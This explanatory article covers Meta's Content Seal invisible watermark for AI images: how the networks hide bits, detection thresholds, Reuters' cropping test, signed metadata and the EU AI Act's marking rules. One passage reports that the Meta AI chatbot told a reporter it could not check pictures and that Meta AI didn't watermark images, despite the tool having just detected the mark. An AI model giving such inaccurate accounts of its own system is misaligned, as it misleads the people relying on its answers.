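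The same photographer also asked Meta AI for pictures in the style of their own work. It agreed when they were logged in to their own account. When they asked from another account, it declined to use their photos but offered to match the style from a written description.

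## The invisible watermark

The safeguard Meta describes in most detail is Content Seal, an invisible watermark hidden in a picture's pixels that software can detect. In its launch post, Meta promises that the signal stays intact "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". At launch, Content Seal covered pictures made with Muse Image in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. Meta planned to extend it to video and opened a preview of a website where people can check a picture for the watermark.

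### How a network hides bits in a picture

A simple way to hide a message would be to store each bit, a zero or a one, in the last digit of one pixel's brightness. Nobody would see the change, but JPEG compression would erase it, because JPEG shrinks files by discarding such tiny variations.

Meta's researchers have published several sturdier systems, which they now group under the name Meta Seal. The Decoder reported that Meta released one of them, Video Seal, with its training code. Video Seal uses two neural networks. The embedder takes a picture and a string of bits and produces a faint pattern, which software adds to the pixels. The extractor takes a picture and estimates the bits.

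Engineers train the two networks together. In each round, the embedder hides random bits in a picture, and software then crops, shrinks or compresses the picture. The extractor tries to read the bits from the damaged copy. The training software counts the wrong bits, measures how visible the pattern is, and adjusts the networks to reduce both.

Over many rounds, the embedder learns to spread each bit widely, because a bit stored only in the top left corner would be lost in any crop that removed that corner. It also learns to avoid the finest detail, which compression discards. Nobody has to work out these rules by hand, but the networks learn to withstand only the kinds of damage that the engineers included, and perhaps similar ones.

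A stronger watermark pattern is easier to read but also easier to see, and hiding more bits leaves less of the picture to carry each one.

Meta has not confirmed that Content Seal works this way, though it probably does. When the company announced its first invisible watermark for AI images in 2023, it described one deep learning model that applied the mark and another that detected it, according to Neowin. In July 2026, Meta told Engadget that Content Seal is proprietary and that it had previously released open-source versions of the technology (*Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*). The published systems are therefore related to Content Seal, but how closely is unknown. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes the same uncertainty about the watermarks in Meta's and Google's products generally.

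### False alarms and missed marks

An extractor produces bits for every picture, even one with no watermark. A detector therefore compares the bits with the expected string and classifies the picture as watermarked if enough of them match.

Suppose the string has 100 bits and the detector requires 80 to match. For an unmarked photo, each bit should match by luck half the time, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 80 matches is

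P = [C(100,80) + C(100,81) + … + C(100,100)] / 2^100 ≈ 5.6 × 10^(−10)

where C(100,80) is the number of ways to choose 80 bits out of 100. This is about 6 false alarms in 10 billion unmarked pictures.

A strict threshold also rejects more genuine marks. The table shows both errors for two levels of damage, which leave each bit with an 85% or 75% chance of being read correctly.

| Matches required, out of 100 | False alarms on unmarked pictures | Marks missed, 85% of bits readable | Marks missed, 75% of bits readable |
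|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.004% | 10% |
| 75 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.3% | 45% |
| 80 | 1 in 1.8 billion | 6.6% | 85% |
| 90 | 1 in 65 quadrillion | 90% | Over 99.9% |

With a threshold of 70, a billion checks of ordinary photos would wrongly flag about 39,000 as made with AI. A threshold of 80 would produce about one false alarm in every two billion checks, but it would miss most of the badly damaged watermarks.

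A longer string reduces both errors. With 256 bits, a detector needs only 177 matches, or 69%, to match the low false-alarm rate of 80 out of 100. If 75% of the bits were read correctly, it would miss about 1.4% of marks, compared with 85% for the 100-bit string. However, 256 bits are harder to hide, so fewer of them might survive the same damage.

These figures assume that the bits read from an unmarked photo are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Real extractors can be biased, so a careful developer would also test the detector on a very large number of ordinary photos.

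Meta hasn't disclosed the length of Content Seal's string or its threshold. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) tests PixelSeal, Meta's open 256-bit image watermark, as a substitute for whatever Meta uses in its products. Meta hasn't published a threshold for PixelSeal either, so the researchers had to set their own with a calculation like the one above. Another team could choose a different threshold and reach a different conclusion about whether the same picture is watermarked.

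### How the detector did after cropping

Reuters tested the detection website within days of the launch, using 40 pictures made with Muse Image. The Indian Express' *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* reports that the website verified all 40 originals. After Reuters cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size, the website failed to verify 22 of them (55%).

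With only 40 pictures, the true failure rate for such crops could be from about 40% to 70%. Even 40% is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that a heavy crop may destroy the signal, a qualification missing from its launch post.

Cropping makes a watermark harder to detect because it removes part of the signal. Suppose an extractor reads each bit correctly 95% of the time by combining faint traces from the whole picture. If a crop left a third of the area and didn't otherwise damage the traces, accuracy would fall to about 83%. A detector that requires at least 80 of 100 bits to match would then miss about 18% of watermarks, up from almost none. The extractor may also have trouble telling which part of the original picture remains.

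A watermark can survive heavy cropping, though. Watermark Anything, another of Meta's open systems, could recover a 32-bit message from a region covering a tenth of a picture or less, with fewer than one wrong bit on average, according to its developers. A message that short is easier to preserve, and it is unclear what Meta gained or lost by designing Content Seal differently.

AI or Not, which sells a competing detector, reports similar results from its own test. Meta's tool recognised 98.1% of original pictures but only 35.3% of cropped or edited ones. The company benefits when Meta's tool looks weak, but its second figure is not far from the 45% that Reuters found.

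Screenshots seem to cause less trouble. Engadget's reporter tried a handful of pictures, and the tool found the mark in edited photos, entirely generated images and screenshots of them. The mark may be harder to detect in a photo taken of a screen. EBU Spotlight (2026), a publication of the European Broadcasting Union, reported that Google's watermark, SynthID, failed that test, but there is no known result for Content Seal.

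None of these tests measured false alarms. Measuring them would take many pictures with no connection to Meta AI, and the website's daily limit would make that slow. The Engadget reporter reached the limit after a handful of uploads.

### What a result means

Meta says a positive result means that someone generated or edited the picture with the Meta AI app or meta.ai. If a photographer uses Meta AI to remove a litter bin from a genuine photo of a protest, the tool should therefore give the same result as for a generated picture of a protest that never happened. Someone could also discredit a genuine photo by making a trivial edit and circulating the marked copy.

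Meta says a negative result means the picture is "unlikely" to have come from those two services, which is too strong for cropped pictures. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that a heavily cropped picture came from Meta AI. If the tool misses 55% of such pictures and never raises a false alarm, a negative result should lower her estimate only to about 35%. It also doesn't tell her whether the picture came from another company's model.

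The tool found no mark in pictures Engadget's reporter had made in older chats with Meta AI. The chatbot also couldn't give people a reliable answer at the time. When the reporter showed it a picture that the website had just identified, it said that it had no way to check and that Meta AI didn't automatically watermark images.

### Which pictures carry it

Several reports gave Content Seal a wider scope than Meta did. TNW wrote that all images made with Muse Image would carry an invisible watermark, and GDN Online, which ran the Reuters report, also described the mark as part of every image. Meta's post mentions only the Meta AI app and meta.ai, and its explanation of the tool's results covers only those two.

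Muse Image also runs in Instagram Stories and WhatsApp, and outside companies can use it through Meta's developer service. Meta hasn't confirmed that pictures from any of these carry the watermark. Pictures from WhatsApp chats with Meta AI are the most likely to have it, since those chats most closely resemble the app, but this is a guess.

In its published research, Meta describes a family of open watermarks that software applies to a finished picture, whatever model made it. If Content Seal works the same way, Meta can switch it on or off for each service without changing Muse Image, so coverage could differ between products. Developers could check whether the paid service's pictures carry the watermark by uploading some to the detection site, but no one has published such a test.

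At launch, the detection tool handled only images. EBU Spotlight reported that by about September it also accepted video, audio and links to public web pages, with a limit of 50 megabytes for videos. Tom's Guide's *Is that image real?* was still recommending the tool on 18 October. The tool's support for video suggests that Meta had begun to watermark some videos, perhaps those from its older video tools, but it is not evidence that Muse Video has been released.

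### Visible labels and signed metadata

Muse Image puts no visible mark on its pictures, although some earlier versions of Meta AI added a small logo in the bottom right corner. In early 2024, Meta planned to label photorealistic pictures from its own generator "Imagined with AI" and to add an invisible watermark and metadata to them, The Decoder reported.

Anyone can read a visible label without special software, but a few words can't describe how much AI was involved. Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024 and found that the label also appeared on photos with only minor edits. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* describes how this surprised creators and led Meta to change the wording to "AI info".

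Metadata is information stored alongside the picture in an image file. The main standard for AI images, C2PA, records which program made or edited the file. The program calculates a short code from the file's contents, adds it to the record, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. If somebody changes the pixels or the record, the code or the signature no longer matches. C2PA can therefore give a detailed history that is hard to forge, whereas a watermark has room for only a few bits.

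But metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata, and *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that social networks often remove metadata from shared pictures to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

| | Invisible watermark | Visible mark on the picture | Signed metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it | People with the right detector | Anyone | People with software that reads it |
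| Screenshot | Usually survives | Survives | Lost |
| Heavy crop | May be lost | Lost if it was in the removed part | Depends on the editing program |
| Detail | A short string of bits | A logo or a few words | Program used, date, edits |

The three methods fail in different ways, so combining them makes sense. OpenAI does this with its images, using both C2PA and Google's SynthID. Content Seal isn't compatible with either.

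Before Muse Image, Meta AI marked its pictures as AI-generated with an ordinary, unsigned metadata field. According to IPTC, which maintains the field's standard, a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator found that Instagram recognised some Meta AI pictures as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they didn't read that field. It is unclear whether Muse Image still fills it in.

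Meta also relies on users to label AI content. Its earlier rules, described on a Meta help page, required people to label realistic AI video and audio on its platforms but not still images. On 2 December 2026, Meta extended the requirement to photorealistic images. Meta can stop recommending posts without the label and accounts that repeatedly break the rule, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations* (2026). Cartoons and minor edits are generally exempt. Instagram is also introducing a warning for people about to post a file with a recognised AI signal.

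### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems, to mark generated or manipulated pictures, video, sound and text in a machine-readable format so that software can detect their origin. Separately, a person or company that uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines deepfakes to include realistic false pictures of places, objects and events as well as people.

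Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force a few days earlier, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were already on the market. Muse Image qualifies for the extra time only if it was available in the EU before 2 August. In its training-data summary, Meta gives the date as 7 July, although neither of its launch announcements mentions the EU. The extension didn't cover the disclosure of deepfakes.

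The rules allow invisible marking, and they don't require any marking for standard editing help or for edits that don't substantially change the original. Private individuals also don't have to disclose deepfakes they make for personal use. EBU Spotlight therefore overstates the rules when it says all AI-generated or modified content has needed a label since 2 August.

The Decoder (2026) asked at launch whether a purely machine-readable watermark like Content Seal would satisfy the Act. It almost certainly doesn't satisfy the requirement to disclose deepfakes, because people must be clearly informed no later than when they first see the content, and they can't see the watermark. A hotel that used Muse Image to add a beach to a realistic photo of its grounds would have to tell viewers it had done so, even if the image contained the watermark.

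An invisible mark can count toward the provider's duty. The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. Content Seal is weakest on interoperability, because other companies' detectors can't read it. The Reuters result also raises a question about robustness, though the Act doesn't require a mark to survive everything. The experts drafting a voluntary EU code on marking wrote in December 2025 that no single technique was enough and asked companies to combine watermarks with metadata.

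Coverage could matter more than either, because the duty applies to a system's output in general. If pictures from Stories or the developer service carried no mark at all, Meta would need another way to comply for the ones it provides in the EU. No regulator is known to have ruled on Content Seal.

### Origin and harm

A watermark can show where a picture came from, but it doesn't stop anyone from making it. Most of the objections Axios reported to the withdrawn Instagram feature were about consent, and a watermark doesn't help people who never agreed to appear in a picture. A fake nude humiliates its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake. Preventing such pictures depends on filters and refusals.

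Watermarks are also weakest against people who intend to deceive, because those people can try to remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't add one. EBU Spotlight mentions tools that are said to remove SynthID, but doesn't establish how well they work.

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared watermarks to other imperfect security measures. She told Reuters that catching only 90% of cases would still be "a great leap from 0".

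Her argument is strong for the many people who share AI pictures without trying to hide anything. A platform can check every upload automatically and add a label before a false picture spreads, which no team of human fact-checkers could do. But she offered 90% as an illustration, not a measurement of Content Seal, and Reuters found a much lower rate for cropped pictures. Partial coverage can also mislead viewers if they start to assume that unlabeled pictures are real.

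In March 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the company to invest in better detection and do more about deceptive AI content. According to Engadget, the board was also concerned that Meta was "inconsistently implementing" watermarks on pictures from its own AI tools. Content Seal can address that concern only if Meta applies it wherever people use Muse Image.
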